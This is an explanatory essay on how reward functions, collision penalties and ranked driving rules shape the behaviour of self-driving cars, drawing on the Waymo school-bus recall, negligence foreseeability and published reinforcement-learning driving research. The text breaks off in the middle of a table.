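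US drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo vehicle driving around one. The road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, the car passed moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

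NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, contains Waymo's explanation. The software had features to stop the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted the intentions of other road users. The software could then classify a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to get out of the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, the car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

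The car broke one rule of the road to comply with another. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritises not obstructing other vehicles over staying stopped, in effect correcting a ranking of rules. The recall notice doesn't specify whether the software stores that ranking as weights, fixed priorities or learned behaviour.

Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. A reward function that counted only injuries would have recorded no harm in any of the 12 cases. Waymo also stated that the cars' sensors could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. A designer relying on estimated harm would make the same argument. But according to the notice, driving past may carry a higher risk of collision than staying put. The stop rule exists to protect children whom a driver has not yet seen, so a rule breach can be a better warning than a harm estimate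 when the estimate is least reliable.

Such a warning is still needed when average safety is good. NPR reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and adds that two independent analyses support the general claim that the cars are safer. But a fault that appears only around school buses barely affects an average taken over more than 100 million miles.

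Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, is also investigating, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

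### Foreseeability as arithmetic

Liability asks more than whether a car broke a rule or hurt somebody. In negligence law, a central condition is foreseeability: a person is not negligent unless he or she foresaw the risk of harm, or a reasonable person in the same position would have. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, a proposal from the University of Virginia and two other universities, try to turn that condition into a calculation. They start from a formula familiar to American courts:

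$$B < P \times L$$

B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If B is less than the expected loss, P × L, Kraus and colleagues treat the accident as foreseeable. Lawyers more often use this formula to decide whether someone took reasonable care, and account for foreseeability in P, so the proposal stretches the legal meaning of "foreseeable" somewhat.

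Their examples resemble the child at the red light. In one, an autonomous car is speeding through a quiet neighbourhood when a ball rolls into the road and a child follows. In the other, the same thing happens on a busy highway, but the car is under the speed limit. To find the burden, they compare the real car's expected cost with the cost of what a reasonable autonomous car would have done. For the loss, they use average American costs per crash: $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury and $7,100 for no injury.

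| | Neighbourhood | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the car's own choice | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost of stopping abruptly | 37,000 | 1,914,000 |
| Burden | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Chance of death / serious injury / no accident | 60% / 25% / 15% | 45% / 15% / 40% |
| Expected loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Foreseeable? | Yes | No |

Stopping on the highway is dangerous because the following vehicle would hit the car and might kill its passengers. Kraus and colleagues conclude that the highway car acted acceptably and the neighbourhood car did not, although the child may die in both cases.

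The verdict depends on when the calculation starts. For the neighbourhood, Kraus and colleagues start three seconds before the accident, because the car cannot predict it at four seconds or avoid it at two. At four seconds, they put the chance of no accident at 100 per cent and the expected loss at $7,100. If the burden stayed at 28,000, the child's death would become unforeseeable. They warn of this, and add that the burden would probably also be smaller at an earlier time.

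Another difficulty is that the burden depends partly on the car's own reward function. If the car had assigned no penalty to driving on, the burden would rise from 28,000 to 37,000, and the accident would look slightly less foreseeable. A manufacturer should not be able to weaken a case against itself by building a less cautious car. Kraus and colleagues call for common units and a library of standards describing how a reasonable autonomous car behaves, but neither exists yet. Their numbers illustrate a research proposal that no court has adopted.

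Such a library would have to cover cases like the collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo vehicle struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, during drop-off hours. These conditions all raise P, and slowing down outside a school is a small burden, so the formula supports a cautious speed. It does not determine whether the car was already going slowly enough, because that depends on what a reasonable autonomous car would have done there.

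### Where least liability and least harm part ways

A company might train its cars to minimise expected liability in order to avoid the moral debate. One drawback, as the highway example shows, is that an unforeseeable death adds nothing to expected liability.

Reductions for the victim's own fault create another gap. Suppose one path carries a 2 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian who is crossing on red, and the other a 1 per cent chance of killing a cyclist who is riding lawfully. A court would hold the company liable for 30 per cent of the loss in the first case and all of it in the second. At $1,869,000 per death, expected liability is $11,214 for the first path and $18,690 for the second. A car that minimises expected liability therefore takes the first path, which doubles the chance of a death. This again discounts harm to unlawful victims, although nobody chose the discount on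 moral grounds.

Damages also vary with the victim. Where courts compensate for lost earnings, injuring a well-paid adult can cost more than injuring a pensioner. A car trained to minimise liability would therefore learn to protect high earners over other people if its sensors picked up any sign of income.

Finally, someone other than the company may bear the legal consequences. In 2018, a prototype Uber vehicle failed to detect Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona with her bicycle, and killed her. Prosecutors charged the human safety driver with negligent homicide. The tort scholar Gregory Keating says in *When AI takes the wheel, who's responsible?* (Puro, 2026) that Uber seems to have faced minimal legal exposure. A reward function based on Uber's own expected liability would have assigned her death a very small penalty.

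The size of these gaps depends on who has to pay and under what conditions. Keating sees three directions the law could take. It could automatically hold an owner or manufacturer responsible for the car's actions, much as a farmer pays when his cow eats a neighbour's grass. It could require every car to carry insurance that pays. Or courts could judge the car as if it were a human driver and then ask whether a better design was feasible.

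If the company paid in full regardless of fault, the two paths above would cost $37,380 and $18,690, and the car would choose the one with fewer expected deaths. The insurance model does not have to require full payment in every case. Under Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, but it can pay less if the injured person was partly to blame.

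### Statutes and regulators in late 2026

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving has the most direct rule on choosing between victims. It requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. As Hölzer summarises it, if the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority, and if the unavoidable choice is between human lives, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

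That ban rules out weights for age or gender in such a choice. It is less clear whether it also rules out a weight for lawful conduct, because crossing on red is an action rather than a trait. A designer could argue that the ban allows a responsibility discount, but would have trouble making the discount fair, since exempting children means sorting people by age.

United Nations Regulation 157 restricts swerving by automated lane-keeping systems, which still rely on a human to take over. According to Hölzer, swerving must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking, must not cause a collision with somebody else in the car's predicted path, and must not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard. The regulation protects people in the next lane regardless of whether the person ahead deserved protection.

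Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for driving and does not rank victims. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also requires these vehicles to travel legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. It therefore aims to keep rule breaches rare, which fits a measured penalty in a reward function better than a demand for zero breaches.

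It was unclear whom California police should cite when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Assembly Bill 1777, whose citation provisions took effect in July 2026, lets them issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

The state can also restrict where the cars operate. In November 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways after several robotaxis had entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a recall over closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from the construction-zone incidents, so a liability term that counted only damages to victims would have assigned them no penalty.

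## Adding harms with fixed weights

A designer who scores several kinds of harm separately can add the scores to the weighted sum that most driving rewards already use. The weights then determine how large a change in one term offsets a given change in any other, even for pairs that the designer never thought to compare.

### Reading the exchange rates

If term i has weight w<sub>i</sub> and term j has weight w<sub>j</sub>, one unit of i counts as much as w<sub>i</sub>/w<sub>j</sub> units of j. This ratio is the exchange rate between them. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves all the ratios unchanged, so a collision penalty of 1,000 is large or small only relative to the rest of the formula.

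Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, publish a reward short enough to read by eye. Their system, LeTS-Drive, takes a simulated car through dense, unregulated city traffic at up to 6 metres per second. The reward adds four terms, where v is the car's speed:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Collision with a road user or obstacle | −1000 × (v² + 0.5) |
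| Each step, depending on speed | 4 × (v − 6)/6 |
| Each deceleration | −0.1 |
| Each lane change | −4 |

The car loses 36,500 points for a collision at full speed (6 metres per second), as many as for 9,125 lane changes, and 500 points for a collision at standstill, as many as for 125. It should therefore change lanes whenever doing so lowers the chance of a full-speed collision by more than 1 in 9,125. The penalty is the same for hitting a pedestrian and hitting a wall, so this seemingly cautious threshold applies to both.

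The trade-off between collisions and waiting is less comfortable. A stationary car loses 4 points per step, and touching an obstacle at 1 metre per second loses 1,500, as much as standing still for 375 steps, or 37.5 seconds at ten steps a second. In the 2019 version of LeTS-Drive, which Knox and colleagues describe, the collision term was the same but each step lost only 0.1 points, so the same touch lost as much as 15,000 steps, or 25 minutes, of waiting. The larger penalty for waiting therefore reduced the relative weight of a gentle collision without any change to the collision term.

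Fixed weights also mean that one term trades off against another at the same rate, whatever their amounts. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two taxis rewarded in proportion to their progress toward the destination. One always stops halfway, while the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both receive the same reward, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. With harms, a constant rate means that enough bruises always outweigh a death.

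### How many collisions a penalty accepts

Knox and colleagues devised a test that converts a collision penalty into a level of safety. It compares reaching the destination, crashing halfway, and staying parked, then finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. They call this the indifference point.

The simplest case has a neat answer. Suppose the reward pays one point per kilometre, deducts C points for a collision and contains nothing else. On a route of L kilometres, a completed drive scores L, a drive that crashes halfway scores L/2 − C, and a parked car scores 0. If a share p of drives succeeds, driving and parking tie when

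$$pL + (1-p)\left(\frac{L}{2} - C\right) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{C - L/2}{L}$$

The left side of the second equation is the number of completed drives per crash. Each covers L kilometres, and the crashed drive adds another L/2, so the distance per collision is

$$L \times \frac{C - L/2}{L} + \frac{L}{2} = C$$

At one point per kilometre, a collision penalty of C therefore still leaves driving worthwhile for a car that crashes every C kilometres, whatever the length of the route. At other rates, the distance is C divided by the points per kilometre. The invented reward for the car and the parked van gave 100 points per kilometre and deducted 50 for a collision, so, ignoring the discount factor, driving is worthwhile for a car that crashes every 500 metres.

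### Nineteen papers from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues applied the test to published research. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, from leading robotics and machine learning venues and a few specialist ones. They examined ten closely, in most cases with help from the people who wrote them. Nine of these gave enough information to calculate the three returns.

Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to the drive that crashed halfway than to the car that stayed parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road safety standards. The other two scored the crash lower, as almost anyone would, but still allowed very frequent crashes. The table compares these two with two that failed: the reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 and one from a 2018 system called CIRL.

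| Reward function | Parked | Completed | Crash halfway | Kilometres per collision at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −120 | −31.4 | −2,342 | 1.02 |
| Crossing a junction with blocked views, 2018 | −1 | 0.8 | −10.1 | 0.11 |
| CARLA, 2017 | 0 | 1,003 | 501 | Crash beats parking |
| CIRL, 2018 | 0 | 36,000 | 16,900 | Crash beats parking |

The preprint prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but both its formula and its final result require about −2,342.

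Even the strictest of the nine, LeTS-Drive, allows a collision about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. That implies the drunk teenagers drive about 2,000 kilometres per police-reported collision. Knox and colleagues assume that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, so the figure for sober teenagers would be about 75,000 kilometres. In the simplest reward function, which gives one point per kilometre, the collision penalty would have to be 75,000 points to require driving as safe as a sober teenager's.

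CIRL is the most instructive failure because it already separates kinds of harm. It deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting a tree or a pole. But it also awards up to 60 points for every tenth of a second at 60 km/h, so driving at that speed for less than a fifth of a second offsets the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Overlapping the opposite lane loses 100 points per step, so doing it for one second is penalized as much as hitting ten pedestrians. For the halfway crash to score below the parked car, the collision penalty would have to exceed 17,000 points. With a smaller penalty, the two-to-one ratio between people and trees has almost no influence on how the car drives.

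Knox and colleagues had to estimate some route lengths and speeds to calculate these figures, and they left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. The junction reward looks especially bad per kilometre because its route is only 20 metres long, but its indifference point is still high when measured per crossing, at one crash in six. The survey covers only research published up to 2020 and includes no manufacturer's reward function from a car on the road.

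### Hints, loopholes and tuning

Collision penalties were this low partly because researchers used rewards to help the program learn as well as to define good driving. Reward shaping helps the program learn by adding hints to the true reward, such as a bonus for staying near the middle of the lane.

Hints can change which policy is best. In the racing game, the reward favoured the centre of the track, and its designers admitted that this made the cars miss the fastest line. None of the eight closely examined papers with shaping separated the hints from the true reward or argued that the best policies would stay the same without them.

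Some forms of shaping are safe. In the best known, the designer scores each situation, and the shaping reward is the change in score from one step to the next. Without discounting, these changes add up over a drive to the final score minus the starting score. If all drives from the same starting point end with the same final score, including drives that end in a crash, shaping adds the same amount to each and cannot change their ranking.

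Other hints can create loopholes that let the learner earn a high return through behaviour nobody wanted. A common one is driving in circles to collect a progress reward repeatedly. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a subtler case in the reward for Roach, an earlier driving system. Roach earns points for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Red lights in the simulator are long and green ones are short, so the policy sometimes learned to sit through the green and collect points at the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down when approaching green lights.

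Knox and colleagues suggest checking for loopholes by scoring a drive that contains the odd behaviour, then scoring the same drive changed only enough to remove it. If the odd version scores higher, the fault is in the reward function and more training will not help.

Researchers often find the weights by trial and error. Eight of the surveyed teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive and adjusted the terms until the driving looked satisfactory. The resulting weights were tuned for one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training, and their effects under other conditions are unknown.

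This procedure is also flawed for harm dimensions because a designer who lowers the pedestrian penalty when the car hesitates too much is fixing a learning problem by changing how much a pedestrian counts. Knox and colleagues accept tuning when it changes only a separate shaping reward, or when watching the car teaches the designer something about good driving.

### When the learner refuses to move

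Researchers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, the agent learns to stay parked. It then gathers no experience and never improves.

If a policy earns one point per kilometre and loses C points per collision, driving scores better than parking only when the policy covers more than C kilometres per collision. A policy early in training that crashes every 5 kilometres will therefore stop moving at any penalty above 5. At a penalty of 75,000, parking is the correct choice for that policy, but it learns little about driving while parked.

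Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to the intended value as the driving improves. For example, the penalty might start at 3, rise to 30 once the policy manages 50 kilometres between crashes, and keep rising in steps to 75,000. If the policy never becomes good enough for the final penalty, it ends up parked, which is the right outcome for a car that drives that badly. Knox and colleagues do not test this schedule.

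Large penalties also make it hard to learn the expected future return from each situation, because that return drops sharply just before a collision. Cai and Hsu therefore train one estimate for collisions and another for everything else, then add the two. They can do this because their reward is a sum. A designer could likewise forecast human and collateral harm separately while still training on the total.

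### Penalising danger before the crash

Raising the collision penalty doesn't help a learner identify which of its earlier actions led to the crash. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) adds a graded risk term that deducts points as the car gets dangerously close to something. The paper also describes an obstacle blocking a car's way. A human driver would wait, but a learner may drive into the obstacle because waiting accumulates a larger penalty than colliding.

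Along one direction, their risk penalty is

$$P = \left[\left(\frac{g}{r}\right)^{4} + 1\right]^{-4}$$

where g is the gap between the two bodies and r is the desired clearance. With a clearance of 2 metres, the penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at 1 metre, 0.06 at 2 metres and practically zero at 4. The full version combines the lengthways and sideways gaps, with exponents that depend on how the vehicles are moving.

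The reward uses two such penalties, one of which has fixed clearances. The other calculates the clearance from a worst case in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible while the car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. With the published settings, two vehicles travelling at 6 metres per second should be 7.4 metres apart. For crossing traffic, time to collision replaces the clearance formula. Only the most dangerous neighbour counts at each step.

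They trained three agents in CARLA on junctions without traffic lights, and tested them on three junctions not used in training. The first agent's reward covered traffic rules and progress. The second added driving style and comfort, and the third added the risk term. The table shows results for the last two agents as percentages of drives.

| Traffic density | Collisions without risk term | Collisions with it | Off-road without it | Off-road with it | Successful without it | Successful with it |
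|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 64.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.75 | 53.9 | 30.5 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 36.3 | 48.4 |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by an average of 21 per cent. This figure matches the fall in percentage points compared with the second agent, so the relative fall is about 40 per cent. The average share of the route completed also rose, from 0.72 to 0.79 in the lightest traffic and from 0.52 to 0.63 in the heaviest.

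But the rate of leaving the road rose by almost 10 percentage points on average, so nearly half of the drives saved from a collision seem to have left the road instead. Whether this reduced harm depends on what was beside the road, and the reward has no term for that. It deducts 50 points for leaving the road at any speed and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed. Rolling slowly onto an empty verge therefore loses more points than hitting another vehicle at 5 metres per second, which loses 45.8.

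This reward function also does poorly on the indifference test. If we count only the rewards at the end of a drive, success earns up to 50 points and a full-speed collision loses 50, so a car that succeeds slightly more often than it crashes gains by setting off. By the standards of Knox and colleagues, the risk term is a hint, because it rewards keeping a distance rather than avoiding injury. The term helped in these tests, but the agent is still a research prototype that crashes in a fifth to two-fifths of its drives.

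### The case for fewer terms

Jaeger and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove almost everything. Their system, CaRL, earns reward only for completing its route:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

RC<sub>t</sub> is the percentage of the route that the car covers in one step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100 points. Each p<sub>t</sub> is a factor for a lesser infraction, such as speeding. It is less than 1 when the car commits that infraction and 1 otherwise. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the drive. T is a final deduction of 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for everything else.

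The only source of reward is finite, so the car cannot collect points by waiting at lights. Jaeger and colleagues also argue that a reward should specify the goal and leave the method to the learner. Hints computed from hand-written driving rules limit the car's performance, because the learner earns the most reward by copying the rules, including their mistakes.

CaRL's most informative experiment compared its reward with Roach's at different batch sizes, the number of driving steps the algorithm pools for each adjustment of the driving policy. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction.

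| Reward | Driving score, batch of 256 | Driving score, batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, few terms | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, the Roach learner got stuck on many routes because standing still scored well on position and heading. With small batches, the longer reward was better. When each reward is used at its better batch size, CaRL leads by only 4 points, which is within the spread between training runs. The main advantage of the short reward is that it works with large batches, which let the team spread training over many simulators.

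They used this to train on 300 million steps, 30 times more than earlier work. The driving score rose to 64, compared with 22 for Roach and 73 for a rule-based planner that receives extra information about each test scenario. CaRL's collision rate was 0.01 with pedestrians and 0.36 with vehicles, compared with 0.45 and 2.42 for Roach. These gaps reflect more data and better training settings as well as a simpler reward. On nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other traffic replayed its recording and 90.6 when it reacted to the car, both the highest scores among learned planners. In all of these tests, the car had perfect information about its surroundings, and nobody has yet shown that the policy works on a real car.

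CaRL still fails the simplest check that Knox and colleagues propose, because it ranks a drive that crashes halfway (50 − 1 = 49) above a parked car (0). Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty T small so that a policy early in training does not lose points by setting off. They argue that a perfect drive earns the highest possible reward, so a policy that solves the problem completely will not crash. This argument covers only the top of the ranking. Real cars will fall short of perfection, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies against one another.

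### Driving among copies of itself

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained driving policies on a much larger scale, using self-play, in which a policy learns among copies of itself. Their system, GigaFlow, drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports GigaFlow's best-known result, which is more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road.

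That is 40 times the distance implied above for sober American teenagers, but the comparison favors GigaFlow because its traffic consisted of copies of the same policy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests how much this matters, using self-play planners trained with either a simple or a complex reward for up to 100 billion steps. The planner with the simple reward almost never caused a collision among copies of itself, but it did worse among cars that followed a standard rule-based traffic model. The complex reward produced the same pattern with a wider gap, and longer training closed neither gap.

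GigaFlow varied the coefficients of its reward during training instead of using one fixed set, so a single policy learned to drive under many different trade-offs and encountered cars that drove differently from itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* attributes the policy's robustness to this variation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports an attempt to reproduce the approach for eventual use in Tartu. The attempt did not match GigaFlow's performance, but it confirmed that changing the coefficients changes the driving as intended.

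With this technique, someone still has to set the weights before the car is deployed, but they can first see how it drives under each setting. *SPACeR* (2025) raises a separate concern that self-play policies which maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. It adds a reward for driving as a model of human traffic would.

### What a short reward leaves out

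CaRL hits far fewer pedestrians than Roach, although its reward treats hitting a pedestrian the same as hitting a bollard. For most drives, then, learning to avoid collisions matters more than weighting them by who or what is hit. Leaving out those weights matters when some harm is unavoidable or when the car must trade one risk for another.

Under CaRL's reward, running a red light at an empty junction ends the drive and loses 1 point, the same as killing a pedestrian. Impact speed doesn't affect the penalty, so once a collision is certain, braking doesn't improve the score. The car even gains slightly by keeping its speed, because it earns points for distance until the drive ends. The LeTS-Drive penalty, by contrast, would fall from 36,500 points to 9,500 if the car slowed from 6 to 3 metres per second. Because CaRL ends the drive at the collision, its score also leaves out any later harm,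 such as injuries to people on the pavement if the car clips a parked van and slides into them.

The reward lost in a collision also shrinks along the route, because most of it comes from progress the car can no longer make. Without discounting, a crash after a tenth of the route loses 91 points and a crash after 95 per cent of it loses 6. Hitting a pedestrian near the destination would therefore count about a fifteenth as much as hitting one near the start. Discounting reduces this difference over most of the journey, since distant progress counts for little anyway, but not over the last stretch. Jaeger and colleagues encountered the extreme case on nuPlan, where the simulation continues after the car has completed its route. They added a small bonus for every moment without a major infraction, so that an infraction after the route was complete would still reduce the total reward.

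The objection to many terms is mainly to rewarding methods, such as holding the middle of the lane. An injury is an outcome, so penalising it does not require a return to long lists of hints. Jaeger and colleagues note that the penalty T can rank infractions. A designer might deduct 3 points for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for hitting an object. Halfway along the route, however, either collision also loses the 50 points left to earn, for totals of 53 and 51. The car would therefore accept a 96 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian to avoid certain contact with the object.

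The pedestrian penalty has to be at least 460 for the car to choose to hit the object whenever the risk to the pedestrian exceeds 10 per cent. If the penalty were that high from the start, an untrained car might well stay parked, so the designer would have to raise it gradually during training.

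## Priorities and limits in place of weights

A designer who wants to rule out the trades that fixed weights allow has two main alternatives. The designer can rank the harms, so that a lower-ranked harm counts only when the higher-ranked ones are tied, or cap expected harm and let the car pursue its other aims below the cap.

### Ranking harms

Mathematicians call strict priority lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. The software first compares two options on the highest-ranked aim. If one option is better on that aim, the software chooses it, regardless of the lower-ranked aims. It compares them on the next aim only if they tie.

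If a designer ranks people above animals and animals above property, a car that must hit either a dog or a parked car will hit the parked car, and it would hit ten parked cars to spare the dog. The designer doesn't have to decide how much property damage is equivalent to harming a dog. The drawback is that a slight harm at a higher rank outweighs even an enormous harm at a lower one, so a person's grazed knee counts for more than a house burning down.

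*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) presents a general format for such rankings. The team worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, and reported that its cars used the method, though they simplified their published examples. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores how badly a course of events breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against hurting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking would lower the score even when the car can no longer avoid a collision.

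A rulebook can leave some rules unranked against each other. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly, y breaks a higher-ranked rule more badly. When every rule has its own rank, this reduces to the dictionary order.

In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
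| a: stay behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: cross the lane boundary | No | Yes | No |
| d: cross it on a longer path | No | Yes | No |

The rule against getting blocked ranks highest and the rule favouring short paths ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, unranked against each other. Every other path then ranks above staying behind the obstacle, and c ranks above d because it is shorter, but the rulebook does not rank b against c. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage because it leaves engineers free to choose where nobody has decided what the car should do. If a regulator later ranks lane keeping above clearance, b becomes the preferred path, and c does if the ranking is reversed.

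They also rank collisions by fault. Suppose a car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle, and would be at fault only for hitting the vehicle. If avoiding at-fault collisions ranks higher than avoiding other collisions, the car will hit the object. Applied strictly, this ranking would also make the car kill a person in its lane to avoid scraping an oncoming car's door. A designer can prevent that by placing a rule about injuries above both collision rules.

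The format still allows weights within a rank. A designer can merge two rules of the same rank into one by adding them with positive weights, which sets an exchange rate between them.

### Testing a ranking against human judgement

In 2024, a scooter rider in Austin fell into the road in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses a video of this as an example of putting collision avoidance ahead of lane keeping. It contrasts the Waymo with a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. The videos don't show whether either car's software ranks these priorities.

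Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules from earlier research and wrote a formula and a violation score for each. For a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, the score is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the energy the person gains. More than 10<sup>35</sup> rankings of 19 rules are possible, so the team sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Their default order starts with safety-critical rules, such as those against collisions. Rules about the road layout come next, followed by rules that make traffic safer and smoother, rules that make the car predictable to others, precautions against foreseeable risks, and finally progress and comfort.

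To test the ranking, they used the Reasonable Crowd dataset, in which people compared pairs of driving paths across 92 scenarios. They estimated which path in each pair the crowd preferred. The ranking chose the same path for 80.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 78.4 per cent for an earlier rulebook and 82.3 per cent for a statistical model trained on the judgements. Individual annotators typically agree with the crowd only about 84 per cent of the time, so a much higher score was hardly possible.

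The result supports the order of the safety rules. But the dataset did not allow progress and comfort to be included, so the result provides no evidence that people would accept a delay of any length for even the smallest gain in safety.

When Chang and colleagues searched for the best ranking in each scenario, keeping the safety-critical group on top, agreement rose to about 86 per cent. The search fitted each ranking to that scenario's own judgements, so this figure is an upper limit and does not predict agreement on new streets. The default ranking sometimes fails, as in one scenario where several pedestrians walk close to the car. It favours a lane change to gain clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the closeness. The ranking fitted to this scenario puts predictability above clearance. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules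 which distinguish who caused a violation could avoid the error.

The ranking depends on the details of the formulas as well as their order. When the team checked only whether the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, the ranking gave a different result for 69 pairs and agreement fell to 79.0 per cent.

### Failures that the ranking exposed

Chang and colleagues then used the rules to find faults in two simulated drivers, a rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They wrote 200 ordinary scenes and reconstructed 27 near-accidents from California collision reports. For each scene, a search program tried 30 combinations of settings, such as vehicle speeds, to find ones that made the driver break rules.

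They measured severity with an error value that adds 2<sup>m</sup> for each broken rule, where m is the number of lower-ranked rules. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce a strict ranking exactly when violations are yes-or-no, but not when scores are graded, because no finite weight makes every tiny improvement on the top rule outweigh any loss on the lower ones.

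| Scenes | Runs with a violation: planner | Runs with a violation: learned policy | Average error: planner | Average error: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

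An error of 1 means the driver broke every rule. In the near-accidents, almost every run contained a violation with either driver, but the planner's average error was at least about twice the other driver's. Counting only the runs with violations would have missed this difference. The percentages do not measure how often either driver fails in normal traffic, because the search was designed to find problems and any broken rule counted as a failure.

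In one run, the driver failed to yield to an oncoming vehicle turning left at a junction and hit it. In another run at the same junction, the driver swerved and avoided the vehicle but left the road and crossed to the wrong side. Under the default ranking, the collision is worse.

### A learner that keeps the ranking

A rulebook can be used to evaluate finished drives, but a learner needs to use the rulebook's ranking during training. Earlier researchers based rewards on rulebooks but added the terms into one number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* keeps the terms separate and ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

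The software has a separate output for each of the five objectives. For every available action, each output predicts a range of possible returns, from bad luck to good, and not just an average. The learner rescales the predictions and builds an ideal profile from the best value at each level of luck. An action's score is minus its average distance from that profile:

$$\text{score}(a) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| Z_k(a) - \max_{a'} Z_k(a') \right|$$

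Z<sub>k</sub>(a) is the rescaled return of action a at luck level k, and K is the number of levels. Two actions tie if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance ε, and the next objective then decides between them. Otherwise, the action with the worse score is eliminated.

An invented example for the safety objective has three levels of luck:

| Action | Bad luck | Middling | Good luck | Score |
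|---|---|---|---|---|
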